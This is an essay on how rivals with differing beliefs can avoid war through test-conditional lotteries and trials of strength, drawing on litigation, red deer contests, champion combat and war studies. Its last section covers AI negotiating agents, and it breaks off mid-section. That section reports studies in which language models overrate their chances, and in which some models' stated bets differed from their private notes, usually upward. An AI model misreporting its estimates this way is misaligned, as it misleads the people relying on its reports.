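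The economist Yasutora Watanabe estimated litigants' beliefs in Florida malpractice cases between 1985 and 1999. At the start of a case, plaintiffs put their chance of winning at 0.96 on average, and defendants put the plaintiff's chance at 0.30. The actual figure was 0.50. For two sides with those beliefs to settle, the combined costs of a trial would have to be about two-thirds of the award. Settlement took 1.7 years on average. Watanabe didn't survey the litigants but inferred their beliefs from when and for how much they settled, so the estimates are only as good as his model of how they bargained.

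In *Pretrial Negotiations under Optimism*, Vasserman and Yildiz (2019) find that optimistic litigants settle as soon as public information about the case arrives. If none arrives, they may settle immediately, just before the trial or not at all, depending on how optimistic they are.

### Odds that depend on a test

Rivals who both expect the next piece of evidence to favour them can agree in advance what each possible result will mean for the lottery odds.

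Litigants sometimes do this with a high-low agreement. They go to trial, but agree beforehand that the defendant will pay a high sum if found liable and a low sum if not. Yildiz notes that this looks odd, since they pay for a trial despite having reached a deal. He cites work by J.J. Prescott, Kathryn Spier and Albert Yoon showing that it can suit people who are optimistic but dislike risk. Each can bet on the verdict, and the agreement protects both from an extreme award.

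Claimants to an indivisible prize could do something similar with a test that costs less than a war. *Test-conditional odds* are lottery odds that the rivals fix in advance for each possible result of a test. Suppose A and B agree to hold an exercise in which A's guns face a larger force. A is certain to pass if the firepower theory is right and certain to fail if the numbers theory is right. A therefore puts its chance of passing at 0.9, while B puts it at 0.2. They agree that A will get lottery odds of 0.8 if it passes and 0.2 if it fails.

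| | By A's estimate | By B's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that A passes | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A's overall chance of the prize | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 |
| Odds for A that this side will accept | At least 0.65 | At most 0.45 |

Both accept, although no fixed odds would have satisfied them. Each is betting on its own theory and expects to win the bet. A thinks it has a 0.74 chance of the prize and B thinks it has a 0.68 chance. These add up to 1.42, so at least one of them is too hopeful. But whichever theory turns out to be right, both do better than they would in a war:

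| | Firepower theory is right | Numbers theory is right |
|---|---|---|
| A: agreement / war | 0.80 / 0.72 | 0.20 / 0.01 |
| B: agreement / war | 0.20 / −0.02 | 0.80 / 0.69 |

How much a test can help depends on how strongly the rivals disagree about its result. Write a for the chance that A gives itself of passing, b for the chance that B gives A, and h and l for the odds after a pass and after a failure. Both sides can accept only if

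(a − b)(h − l) ≥ (p_A − p_B) − (c_A + c_B)

The right-hand side is the part of the optimism gap that war costs don't cover, which is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 here. The left-hand side is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. With fixed odds, h equals l and the left-hand side is zero, so only the costs of war can cover the gap.

This kind of bet is safer when the rivals have different priors than when they have private information. If A might know something that B doesn't, B should wonder why A is so keen on this particular test, just as Alice should wonder why Bob is willing to bet on the dice. When only their priors differ, B knows everything A knows and thinks A is wrong.

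### Whether the loser of the test would still accept

The rivals agreed to these odds before the test, and the one disappointed by the result may then prefer to fight. With a test as decisive as this one, though, neither side will want to break the agreement. After a pass, both are sure of the firepower theory and put A's chance of winning a war at 0.87, so they accept any lottery that gives A odds of 0.72 or more. After a failure, both put A's chance at 0.16 and accept odds for A from 0.01 to 0.31. The agreed odds of 0.8 after a pass and 0.2 after a failure are within these ranges.

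The lottery odds have to shift about as much as the test result shifts the two sides' beliefs about who would win a fight, or the bet could fail. Giving A odds of 0.7 after a pass and 0.35 after a failure would satisfy both sides before the test, since A would put its overall chance of winning the prize at 0.665 and B would put it at 0.42. But if A passed, it would rather fight than accept 0.7, and if A failed, B would rather fight than let A have 0.35.

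Most tests are less decisive, and the two sides may interpret the result differently. The side that the test favours will still accept the agreed odds of 0.8 and 0.2. A's estimates after the two results must average 0.8, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is, so after a pass it can't put its chance of winning above 0.89. It will then accept odds of 0.74 or more, so it will accept 0.8. The same reasoning applies to B after a failure.

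The side that the result goes against may refuse the lottery. After a failure, A accepts odds of 0.2 only if it puts its chance of winning a war at 0.35 or less. After a pass, B accepts only if it puts A's chance at 0.65 or more. Suppose A blames a failure on the weather and lowers its estimate only to 0.6. War is then worth 0.45 to A and the lottery 0.2, so A fights unless something binds it to the agreement. Before signing, B would be wise to ask what A would think if it failed.

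### Efficient plans and good predictions

The odds of 0.8 and 0.2 keep the peace, but they aren't the best the two sides could do by their own estimates. A general result in Andrew Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) explains why. Critch considers two players with different beliefs who build a machine to act for both of them, and asks which plans for the machine are efficient. A plan is efficient if no other plan is better for one player and at least as good for the other, with each judging by its own beliefs.

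Every efficient plan maximises a weighted sum of the two players' expected utilities, each calculated from that player's own beliefs. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A gives a pass a 0.9 chance while B gives it 0.2. After a pass, A's interests count 4.5 times as much as B's (0.9/0.2), so the plan should favour A. After a failure, B's interests count eight times as much as A's (0.8/0.1), so it should favour B. In general, efficiency alone requires multiplying each player's weight by the probability that player gave to what actually happened, so the plan increasingly favours whoever predicted better.

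When only one side can have the prize, the favoured side gets it outright, so the efficient odds are 1 after a pass and 0 after a failure. By their own estimates, A's chance of the prize rises from 0.74 to 0.9, and B's rises from 0.68 to 0.8.

These odds are harder to enforce, however. After a failure, war is still worth about 0.01 to A, slightly more than nothing, so A would fight. It would have much more reason to fight if it doubted the test. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), which extends the result, recommends making such bets explicit when people with different beliefs draw up a contract, because each side may then find the contract more attractive. It adds that both must remain willing to uphold the contract once the bets are settled. Rivals with armies therefore have a reason to give up some of the efficient bet and leave the loser of the test a real chance in the draw.

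## Trials of strength that show who would win

The exercise in the last section was certain to show which theory of battle was right, but rivals rarely have a test that good. They can more often arrange a *trial of strength*, a limited contest that is less destructive than a war and gives some evidence of who would win one. The stronger side may lose the trial by chance, but both sides still change their estimates after seeing the result, and this can bring the estimates close enough for the rivals to agree on a lottery.

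### What makes a trial useful

The result of a trial has to depend on the same things that would decide a war. A chess match between two kings is easy to hold and hard to rig, but its result is not evidence of how strong their armies are.

A weak side must also be unable to fake a good result. A general can make an army look larger at a parade by borrowing men from a neighbour or marching the same regiment past twice. A wrestling match between soldiers is harder to fake, although each side will send its best wrestlers and a war depends more on the average soldier.

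The trial must take far fewer lives and resources than the war it might prevent. Like any other proof of strength, it must also not reveal the means by which a side would win that war.

These requirements conflict. A contest that looks more like war is usually better evidence of who would win, but it also kills more people and shows each side more about how the other fights.

### How a result changes the two estimates

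Suppose A puts its own chance of winning a war at 0.8 and B puts A's chance at 0.4. They have different priors and have already shared all their information, so only new evidence can change their minds. Both accept that whoever would win the war wins each trial of strength with probability 0.8, and that luck in one trial has no effect on the next.

Each side starts with the ratio of A's chance of winning the war to A's chance of losing it. This ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4 by A's estimate and 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 by B's. A's chance of winning a trial is 0.8 if it would win the war and 0.2 if it would lose, so when A wins a trial, both sides multiply their ratios by 4. A's ratio becomes 16, which puts A's chance of winning the war at 16/17, or 0.94. B's ratio becomes 8/3, which puts that chance at 8/11, or 0.73. When A loses a trial, both sides divide their ratios by 4.

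The last column of the table is for a war that reduces each side's payoff by 0.15, so some lottery is acceptable to both sides if the gap is at most 0.3.

| Trials so far | A's estimate | B's estimate | Optimism gap | Acceptable range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | None |
| A wins one | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.79 to 0.88 |
| A loses one | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.36 | None |
| One win each | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | None |
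| A wins two | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.83 to 1 |
| A loses two | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.05 to 0.19 |

One win for A makes a lottery possible, but one loss does not. After a loss, A goes from confident to doubtful, but B, who already expected to win, becomes nearly certain. If war cost each side 0.10, even a win for A would not make a lottery possible, because the gap of 0.21 would exceed the combined cost of 0.20.

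The two sides never resolve their original disagreement, and A's ratio stays six times B's after any number of trials. The gap closes only because both become nearly sure who would win, and a sixfold difference in the ratio matters less when the chance is 98% than when it is about even. If A wins the first trial and loses the second, the gap goes from 0.21 back to 0.40, so rivals who have reached an acceptable range should hold the draw instead of running another trial.

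Less accurate trials take longer to produce a lottery that suits both rivals. If the rival who would win the actual contest wins each trial only 60% of the time, A must be two trials ahead before the rivals' estimates of its chance of winning become 0.9 and 0.6. The only lottery that then suits both gives A a 0.75 chance. If the results go against A, it must be five trials behind before any lottery suits both.

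The rivals also have to agree beforehand on how accurate the trial is. If A thinks the eventual winner wins 80% of trials and B thinks the results are pure chance, a trial win for A raises A's estimate of A's chance of winning from 0.80 to 0.94 and leaves B's at 0.40. The gap between their estimates widens from 0.40 to 0.54.

### How much a trial can cost

Suppose the two sides hold trials until there is a lottery both would accept, and then choose the odds in the middle of the range acceptable to both. With war costs of 0.15 each, they stop when A is one win ahead or two behind. This takes 1.4 trials on average if A is stronger and 2.1 if B is.

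A expects about 0.70 from this plan, compared with 0.65 from fighting immediately, and B expects 0.51 instead of 0.45. Dividing each side's gain by the number of trials it expects shows that both would agree to the plan as long as a trial costs each of them less than about 0.03 of the prize, a fifth of what a war costs.

Without a lottery, the trials would have to continue until one side would rather give up the prize than fight for it. B would give up once it was two wins behind, and A once it was three behind. That takes 3.2 trials on average if A is stronger and 4.5 if B is, more than twice as many as with the lottery. Animals cannot draw lots, so they have to settle their contests this way.

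### Roaring stags

The biologist Geoffrey Parker argued in 1974 that animals should use the early part of a contest to assess each other's fighting ability, which he called resource holding power. An animal that can tell it is weaker does better to leave before either is hurt. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) showed that when contestants can see a difference between them, evolution usually favours settling the contest by that difference, without a serious fight. Serious fights occur when the animals have imperfect information about that difference.

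Red deer stags, which compete for groups of hinds during the autumn mating season, or rut, have good reason to avoid a fight. Clutton-Brock (1982), in *The Functions of Antlers*, reports that on the Isle of Rhum in Scotland, fighting permanently injures as many as 6% of rutting stags each year, and about a quarter show some damage, such as a broken antler. In two samples of Russian red deer, rutting caused 13% and 29% of adult male deaths. Among European moose in Poland, fights killed about 4% of bulls a year, and a bull that faces that risk for ten years has about a one in three chance of dying in a fight.

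Contests between stags usually go through stages. Wildlife Online's *Red Deer Breeding Biology* describes how a challenger and the stag holding the hinds first roar at each other, sometimes for an hour or more, reaching three or more roars a minute. If neither leaves, they walk stiffly side by side a couple of metres apart. They lock antlers and push only after this walk. A rutting stag fights about five times in three weeks.

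Caswell, writing for hunters on the website of an Australian shooting association, says that about half of these contests end after the close-range roaring and about half of the rest end after the parallel walk, which would leave a quarter that might become fights. He gives no source, so the figures may be only a hunter's impression. There is firmer scientific evidence on which fights stags avoid. In *The logical stag*, Clutton-Brock, Albon and colleagues (1979) found that stags fight most often when there is most to gain and tend not to fight rivals they are unlikely to beat.

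Roaring meets the conditions for a useful trial rather well. Clutton-Brock, who wrote a 1979 paper on roaring with Steve Albon, explained in a 2016 interview with Sridhar why a weak stag can't fake it. During the rut, stags roar several times a minute, day and night, and don't eat. As they tire, their roars become quieter and less frequent. A fight is mostly a pushing match, which depends on the same muscles and condition. A challenger also has to use energy to learn how strong his rival is, because the rival roars slowly until the challenger roars at his own full rate.

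Clutton-Brock and Albon also played recorded roars to stags. Later experimenters altered the recordings to find out which features of a roar stags respond to. In *Red deer stags use formants as assessment cues during intra-sexual agonistic interactions*, Reby, McComb and colleagues (2005) changed the formants, the resonances of the passage between the voice box and the mouth. Larger animals have longer passages and so lower formants. Stags paid more attention to the roars that seemed to come from larger animals and roared back more often. *Do Red Deer Stags (Cervus elaphus) Use Roar Fundamental Frequency (F0)* reports that changing the pitch made no clear difference, though the experiment included only a small number of stags. Stags therefore seem to use the part of the roar that reflects body size.

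Clutton-Brock doubts that stags judge each other's strength by their antlers. A stag does lose status when one of its antlers is cut off, but that may be because any rival would be quick to attack a disarmed opponent. Many of the studies that linked antler size to fighting ability included animals of very different ages, and one compared a two-year-old with three three-year-olds, two of which were castrated.

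Even the evidence that voices show who would win is disputed. Jennings, Elwood and colleagues (2012), in *Vocal rate as an assessment process during fallow deer contests*, recorded 51 fights between 42 fallow deer bucks in a Dublin park. Winners groaned 3.8 times a minute and losers 5.2 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Each buck's rate did follow his opponent's, so they were listening to each other, but the better fighter did not groan more. However, the sample contains only contests that led to a fight, so it would not include any weaker bucks that groaning had already persuaded to leave.

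Walking side by side may not prevent many fights, at least among fallow deer. *Is the parallel walk between competing male fallow deer* found that the walks tend to accompany fights, and that the eventual loser starts the walk more often than the winner does. One suggestion is that the walk lets a male withdraw without losing status.

### Does a contestant judge its rival or only itself?

Parker's argument requires an animal to compare its strength with its rival's. Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar's sequential assessment model of 1983 is the best-known model of how it might do so. Each contestant starts with a poor idea of which is stronger, and every push or display gives it another rough reading. The average of many readings is more accurate than a single one. For example, if one reading is typically off by 0.4, the average of 16 independent readings is typically off by only 0.1. An animal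 stays until its average shows that it would probably lose, so evenly matched animals fight longest.

An animal could also ignore its rival and keep fighting until it has spent as much energy or suffered as much injury as it can bear, which biologists call self-assessment. For years, they took short fights between unequal animals as proof that the animals compared themselves with each other. *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests*, a study of pigs, credits Taylor and Elwood with showing that self-assessment produces the same pattern.

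An unequal fight can be shorter than an even one even if neither animal has judged the other. Suppose that each animal fights until its stamina runs out. If one can last ten minutes and the other nine, the fight takes nine minutes. If the other can last only three, it takes three. A better test of whether animals judge their rivals is to match the same weak animal with different opponents. If it judges only itself, it lasts three minutes against any stronger opponent. If it compares itself with its rival, it gives up sooner against a very strong one.

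Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025), in *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, used tests of this kind to compare 36 species. Species with a lot to lose from contests consistently assessed only themselves, and species with little to lose showed no consistent pattern. The researchers had expected animals with dangerous weapons to assess their rivals most carefully, because those animals had the most to lose from a hopeless fight.

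Massote and colleagues suggest that in species whose fights are dangerous, an animal that runs away loses much of its chance to breed, so it has to fight whoever the opponent is. Like claimants who value a shrine very highly, these animals would save little by avoiding a fight, compared with what the prize is worth to them. This explanation is untested, and the researchers had to infer the harm from how each species fights, because for most species nobody knows how much a fight harms an animal over its lifetime.

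Fights between groups may work in a similar way. *Collective self-assessment in banded mongoose intergroup contests* reports that groups of mongooses judge their own strength but not their rival's. If human armies did the same, they would learn little from a trial of strength until one of them was exhausted, and the trial would do almost as much harm as a war.

Sometimes it makes sense to withdraw early, though. *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1981) models a contest in which the animals can learn about each other only by fighting more rounds, each of which does them some harm. Natural selection favours short contests when this harm is large compared with the value of the prize, when each round is good evidence of ability, and when one animal is much stronger. A and B likewise need fewer trials when war would be more destructive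 or the trials are more accurate.

### Nothing fights, champions and mock trials

People have also fought small fights before large ones. Roy Rappaport's *Pigs for the Ancestors* (1968) describes warfare among the Tsembaga, a group of about two hundred people in the New Guinea highlands. A war began with what they called a nothing fight, in which warriors stood behind large shields on agreed ground and shot arrows at each other from a distance, sometimes for days. Few people died. If the quarrel continued, the two sides began a true fight at close range with axes and spears.

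During a nothing fight, each side could see how many warriors and allies the other had brought, and neutral neighbours had time to argue for peace. Andrew Vayda, another anthropologist who worked in the region, thought that groups used the fights to learn about each other's strength. It is hard to say how often the fights stopped a war, because Rappaport arrived after the wars had ended and relied on the memories of people who were probably more likely to forget quarrels that hadn't led to war.

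In single combat, each army sends out a champion. This is a poor trial, because one man's skill is weak evidence about thousands of others. It is closer to a lottery whose odds depend on the two champions, and it can keep the peace only if the losing army accepts the result. Ancient literature has four famous examples:

| Contest | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|
| Menelaus and Paris, in the *Iliad* | An archer broke the truce and the armies fought |
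| David and Goliath, in the First Book of Samuel | The Philistines had promised to submit if Goliath lost, but they ran and the Israelites pursued them |
| Three hundred Spartans and three hundred Argives, in Herodotus | Both sides claimed victory and the armies fought |
| The Horatii and the Curiatii, in Livy | Alba accepted Roman rule, but its leader soon betrayed Rome |

Only the last of these four combats prevented a battle, and not for long. The accounts are partly legend, and a combat that quietly ended a quarrel would have made a less memorable story, so one in four isn't a reliable estimate of how often champions kept the peace.

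The Spartans and Argives were fighting over Thyrea, a border district. By nightfall, two Argives and one Spartan were still alive. The Argives ran home to report that they had won because more of them had survived. The Spartan stayed on the field and took the armour from the dead, and his side claimed victory because the Argives had left. The two sides had not agreed in advance whether having more survivors or staying on the field would count as winning.

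Military exercises show a rival how many troops an army can move, how fast it can move them, and how well its units work together. But the army chooses what to show, and can leave out what it does badly. An exercise can also hide preparations for war. In 1973 Egypt held repeated manoeuvres near the Suez Canal, which helped Israel's commanders to dismiss the build-up before the October attack as another exercise. Since the 1980s European states have told each other about large exercises in advance and invited observers, mainly to show that they are not about to attack. Nobody can count the wars that exercises have prevented, because there is no record of what the rivals would have done without them.

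Lawyers have come closest to designing a trial of strength. In 1977 two American companies, Telecredit and TRW, were fighting an expensive lawsuit over patents. Each side's lawyers argued a shortened version of their case before senior executives from both companies, with a neutral adviser present. The hearing took two days, and the executives then settled in about half an hour.

A few years later, Thomas Lambros, a federal judge in Ohio, began using summary jury trials. Lawyers presented brief versions of their cases to ordinary jurors, who returned a nonbinding verdict. The result should track the outcome of a real trial because the jurors come from the same pool, and the process takes a day or so instead of weeks. But a lawyer may hold back the best evidence to surprise the other side in court.

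Most of these cases settled, but so do most civil cases that never have a mock trial. In 1986 the judge and economist Richard Posner looked at statistics from Lambros's court and found no clear sign that the procedure had helped it handle more cases. To measure the benefit properly, a court would have to choose at random which of a set of similar cases had mock trials, then compare how many settled with and without one.

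### Battles as trials

If rivals don't hold a trial before the war, the war itself may serve as one. Wagner (2000), in *Bargaining and War*, argues that states can negotiate while they fight, so a war is not a single costly lottery. Most states have no need to fight until one side is helpless. Each battle gives them evidence about how such a fight would end, and they can settle when their expectations are close enough.

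Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, adds that warring states learn from both the results of battles and each other's offers. A state can adjust an offer to mislead its enemy, but it can't pretend to have won a battle it lost. In his model, states still learn more from offers than from battles, because a side shows its strength by refusing reasonable terms and bearing the losses of another month of fighting. Fighting stops when neither side can learn more from it, which may be long before either expects defeat.

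A battle is a destructive way to test strength, and it changes the strength being tested. If A wins but loses a third of its army, the victory is evidence about A's army as it was before those losses.

Powell, who had defended the lottery over indivisible prizes, objects that this theory can't explain long wars, because the two sides would have to be learning implausibly slowly. He cites Fearon's observation that the fighters in a civil war usually understand each other's strength, tactics and determination quite well after a few years, yet such wars often continue for many more.

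The earlier example supports Powell. With estimates of 0.8 and 0.4 and war costs of 0.15 each, if the eventual winner wins 80% of the battles, about two battles are enough to make a lottery possible. It would take 35 or 45 battles only if the eventual winner won about 55% of them. Some wars may be like that, with inconclusive fighting in bad terrain, and new allies and weapons can make old evidence out of date. But after one side has won several clear victories, private information and different priors are a weak explanation for why the other is still fighting. The losing side more likely doubts that the enemy would keep to a settlement, which is Powell's own explanation. A lottery would not help in that case, because the loser could not rely on the winner's promises.

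### Holding back in a trial, or refusing one

All these calculations assume that both sides try to win the trial. In the example, A expects 0.65 from war and 0.70 from honest trials followed by a lottery, before subtracting the resources the trials use. If A deliberately lost a trial, B might neglect its defences. Losing on purpose and then attacking would be better for A if it raised A's chance of winning the war by more than 0.05.

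*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) uses China's entry into the Korean War as a case of this kind. Chinese troops attacked the advancing United Nations forces in late October 1950, then broke off contact in early November. General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander, concluded that they were not a serious threat and resumed his advance on 24 November. A much larger Chinese force struck the next day. China could have shown more of its strength earlier to get MacArthur to stop, but it would have lost the advantage of surprise.

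Because of this, B shouldn't treat a poor performance by A as reliable evidence of weakness if A would gain from an ambush. A good performance is safer evidence, since a weak side can't simply choose to perform well. The trial is most reliable when neither side could exploit the other's complacency, for example because both armies are already on full alert.

A weak side will often refuse a trial, because the result would probably show its weakness. Strong sides may refuse too, as with other proof of strength, so how much B learns from a refusal depends on how often strong sides refuse. Suppose half of all claimants are strong and every weak one refuses. If a quarter of the strong ones also refuse, a refusing claimant is strong with probability 0.125/0.625 = 0.2. If three-quarters of the strong ones refuse, the probability is 0.375/0.875, or about 0.43, and B learns very little from a refusal.

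A side may also refuse a trial because the present estimates suit it. After A has won one trial in the example, the two sides could agree on lottery odds of 0.83. B might ask for another trial first, hoping to even the score. A should refuse, because if A lost, there would again be no lottery that both would accept.

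## Whether AI agents built on the same model would agree

Rivals may one day leave this bargaining to AI agents, and both agents may run on the same language model. Every copy of a model has the same training and the same weights, which are the numbers its developer sets during training, so the two agents should start with nearly the same prior. For example, they would have little reason to disagree about whether firepower or troop numbers win battles.

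Once the copies start work, though, each reads its own side's instructions and files. This material, called the model's context, acts as private information. If it contained only evidence, the copies could settle any disagreement by sharing their files or honestly exchanging estimates, but it also includes an instruction to represent one side.

### How alike two copies are

Even copies with identical contexts sometimes give different answers, because models choose their words partly at random. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested nine models on about 750 strategic decisions each, repeating every decision five times. On average, the most common choice made up 98% of the answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 87% from GPT-5, 78% from DeepSeek-v3.2 and 69% from Qwen3-30B. The shared prior is therefore only approximate, and how closely copies agree depends on the model.

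Copies of the same model are too alike for some purposes. If two copies each named a number from 1 to 6 to create a random event, as an earlier section suggested, they might always name the same one. Their sum would then always be even, so its remainder after dividing by 6 would never be 1. Under a plan in which they keep the peace only when the remainder is 1, they would never keep it.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) measured how often copies of the same model agree in versions of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. One player, Row, should pick each option half the time, so two copies playing Row should agree half the time. When the models reasoned before answering, copies with the same prompt agreed in at least 83% of Row's decisions, with one exception for Gemini. Access to a source of random numbers lowered agreement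 to about half for several models, but copies of Gemma 4 still agreed 93% and 98% of the time in the more lopsided versions. Rivals who use copies of the same model should therefore have a separate device run the draw.

### Two copies that both expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates among ten language models on six policy motions. Over three rounds, each side wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a rebuttal and a final speech after reading the earlier rounds. After each speech, the model privately bet between 0 and 100 that it would win and explained the bet.

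The models' average estimate of their own chance of winning rose from 72.9% after the opening to 83.3% after the final speech. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended with estimates of at least 75%. Prasad and Nguyen then had copies of the same model debate each other. The table adds the optimism gap implied by the average bets.

| Debaters | Average bet after opening | Average bet after final speech | Gap after opening | Gap after final speech |
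|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Copies that knew their opponent was equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| The same, with each side's bets visible to the other | 63.5% | 74.2% | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Copies that knew their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0 | 0.14 |

If these were estimates of who would win a war that costs each side 0.15, the copies in the second row could have agreed on lottery odds after their opening speeches, but only narrowly. By the end of the debate, no odds would have been acceptable to both.

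The third row comes closest to the honest exchange of estimates that leads perfect reasoners to agree. Each copy could see that the other also expected to win, yet both grew more confident. Some of the bets may not have been honest, because when a model's private notes gave a number, the bet differed from it in about a fifth of cases, and in those cases the bet was usually higher.

Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both sides to have a chance of winning above 75%. That is true of the actual chances, but two rational debaters could both estimate their chances that high if each knew something the other didn't, like the two strong armies in an earlier section. The average bets are better evidence of bias. Every debate has one winner, so well-calibrated bets would average 50% across all the debates, whatever each side knew privately. By the final bet, the debaters had also read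 everything except each other's last speech, so neither knew much that the other didn't.

Prasad and Nguyen can't say which side deserved to win each debate, because their AI judges disagreed with each other, sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate, and favoured the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time. These problems don't affect the comparison with 50%, since an advantage for one side is an equal disadvantage for the other.

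The bias also varied between models. In the second version, the average opening bet ranged from 77% for a small DeepSeek model to 43% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 56%. Human college debaters in an earlier study gave themselves a 65% chance on average, about the same as the copies, though their estimates varied much more.

### Why taking a side might cause the bias

An agent that has just written a speech for one side has that side's best arguments in its context. If it judges the debate from those arguments, it will probably overrate its chances. It may also sound confident because it is imitating human advocates. Language models learn by predicting text that people have written, and advocates in that text rarely say they expect to lose.

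Prasad and Nguyen suggest more general causes, such as training that rewards confident-sounding answers and training data with too few examples of failure. These could make a model too sure of any conclusion, including that its opponent will win. These causes alone don't explain why the confidence favours the model's own side.

Other experiments confirm that a role changes a model's judgement, but the effects are sometimes small and vary in direction. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) had models summarise court cases for different readers. Summaries for a defence lawyer left out more facts than summaries for a judge and slightly favoured the defendant. Summaries with no assigned reader often favoured the same party even more. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models playing a person who had posted an opinion online with models predicting that person's reaction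 from outside. The role-playing models gave way to counterarguments more readily. A negotiating agent might therefore be overconfident about winning and still concede too much when its opponent argues well.

Changing the instructions reduced the bias in the debates. When Prasad and Nguyen asked each model to consider why its opponent might win, average confidence rose by only 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%. The gap was still 0.40 at the end, so the prompt mostly kept the bias from growing during the debate. Confidence rose by 6.7 points among copies that believed they faced a highly skilled opponent, compared with 11.1 points among those that expected an equal.

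### What newer models do

Developers have since replaced the models in these debates, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026. More recent evidence comes from tests in which models predict their own success at tasks, play games or make forecasts.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, found that every model it tested was overconfident about completing tasks, and that several became more overconfident as they worked. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling which tasks they would complete, though Claude models did improve. The models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates. Such an agent would turn down a fair lottery because, like an optimistic prince, it would overestimate its chance of winning the prize without one.

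In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of solving a computing task before they started. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. The models gave lower estimates on the harder of two sets of tasks, but their success rates fell by more. The results show that overconfidence persists in newer models, but they don't show that taking a side makes it worse, because none of the tasks had an opponent.

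*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports 320 games that could end in war. Four models each played 20 games under each of four sets of rules, apparently against copies of themselves. War broke out in 65% of the basic games, in 42.5% of those in which the agents could communicate, and in every game in which they knew play would stop after exactly ten periods. GPT-5 had the highest rate of war, at 96.3% of its games. Sharing a model doesn't guarantee peace, but many of these wars may have come from the incentives in the game rather than from disagreement about who would win.

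Agreement may also depend on how agents react to losing. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), every agent filled in one questionnaire after being told it had won a debate and another after being told it had lost, regardless of the real result. Agents blamed their opponents' tactics or the rules more often when told they had lost. An agent that reacts this way after losing a trial of strength might refuse the agreed odds.

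### Whether copies agree by talking

Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, gave two copies of a model opposing personas and had them spend ten rounds discussing a choice between two options that had no correct answer. Disagreement became less common over the rounds, and a simple rule predicted the share of pairs in agreement fairly well. To illustrate the rule with made-up numbers, suppose that each round a disagreeing pair has a 10% chance of coming to agree and an agreeing pair has a 2% chance of falling out. After ten rounds about 60% of pairs agree, and in the long run about 83% do.

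Under this rule, a pair that has argued for eight rounds is no closer to agreement than one that has argued for two. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's rational agents do get closer, because each time one repeats an estimate, the other can eliminate some possibilities. The rule describes many conversations pooled together, so some individual pairs may have reasoned that way.

Simhi and colleagues also measured agreement inside the models, by training a classifier on their internal activity. When a model changed its position, its words changed before the internal measure fully did. The measure fluctuated too much within single conversations to show whether a particular agent meant what it said.

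Agreement between copies is less useful if they agree on a wrong answer. In the 6,925 debates in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026), three copies of a model answered exam questions separately and then discussed them for three rounds. In 253 debates, the copies started with a correct majority and ended with a wrong one. Keeping the first majority every time would have prevented 251 of these losses but also 804 corrections, so discussion helped overall. The rate at which copies abandoned a correct majority ranged from zero for a DeepSeek model to an average of 25% for six Qwen models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers about equally often, but Llama lost correct majorities about four times as often.

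Forecasting is closer to estimating who would win a war. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) gave 202 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to groups of three models. Each model made a forecast, read the others' forecasts and reasoning, and revised its own. Groups with one copy each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved their accuracy by about 4%. Groups of three copies of one model got slightly worse, though that could be chance. On an exam question, a copy may recognise a good argument that it had missed. This happens less often in forecasting, where a copy probably learns little from reading its own reasoning back.

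The copies in those groups gained nothing even when each had different background information. But that information didn't make individual forecasts more accurate either, so there may have been nothing useful to pool.

In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026), two agents each saw half of a six-by-six maze, so they had to pool their information by sending each other messages about the next move. Exchanging probabilities should work better than naming a move, because a probability also shows how strong the evidence is. For GPT-5 and two versions of GPT-5.4, it worked no better or worse. When Shi and colleagues corrected the stated probabilities with a formula learned from 100 other mazes, the success rate after four rounds at least doubled.

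Rivals for a single throne have no such record to learn from. Letting the agents say more didn't solve the problem either. When Shi and colleagues passed along each agent's full answer, GPT-5.4-nano and an older model solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when a single agent saw the whole map.

### A copy that has both files and no side

The maze result suggests giving both sides' files to one more copy that represents neither. This would pool the evidence and remove the instruction that may cause the bias. The models in Schneider and Schramm's study had no stake in the answers, and their forecasts were reasonably well calibrated.

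Christian and Mazor (2026) tested something close to this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They wrote 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates over cleaning, with one account from each party. The model always read both accounts in full and then had to choose a side. The accounts stayed the same across versions, but their order and labels varied, so the same account was "my side" in one version and "their side" in another.

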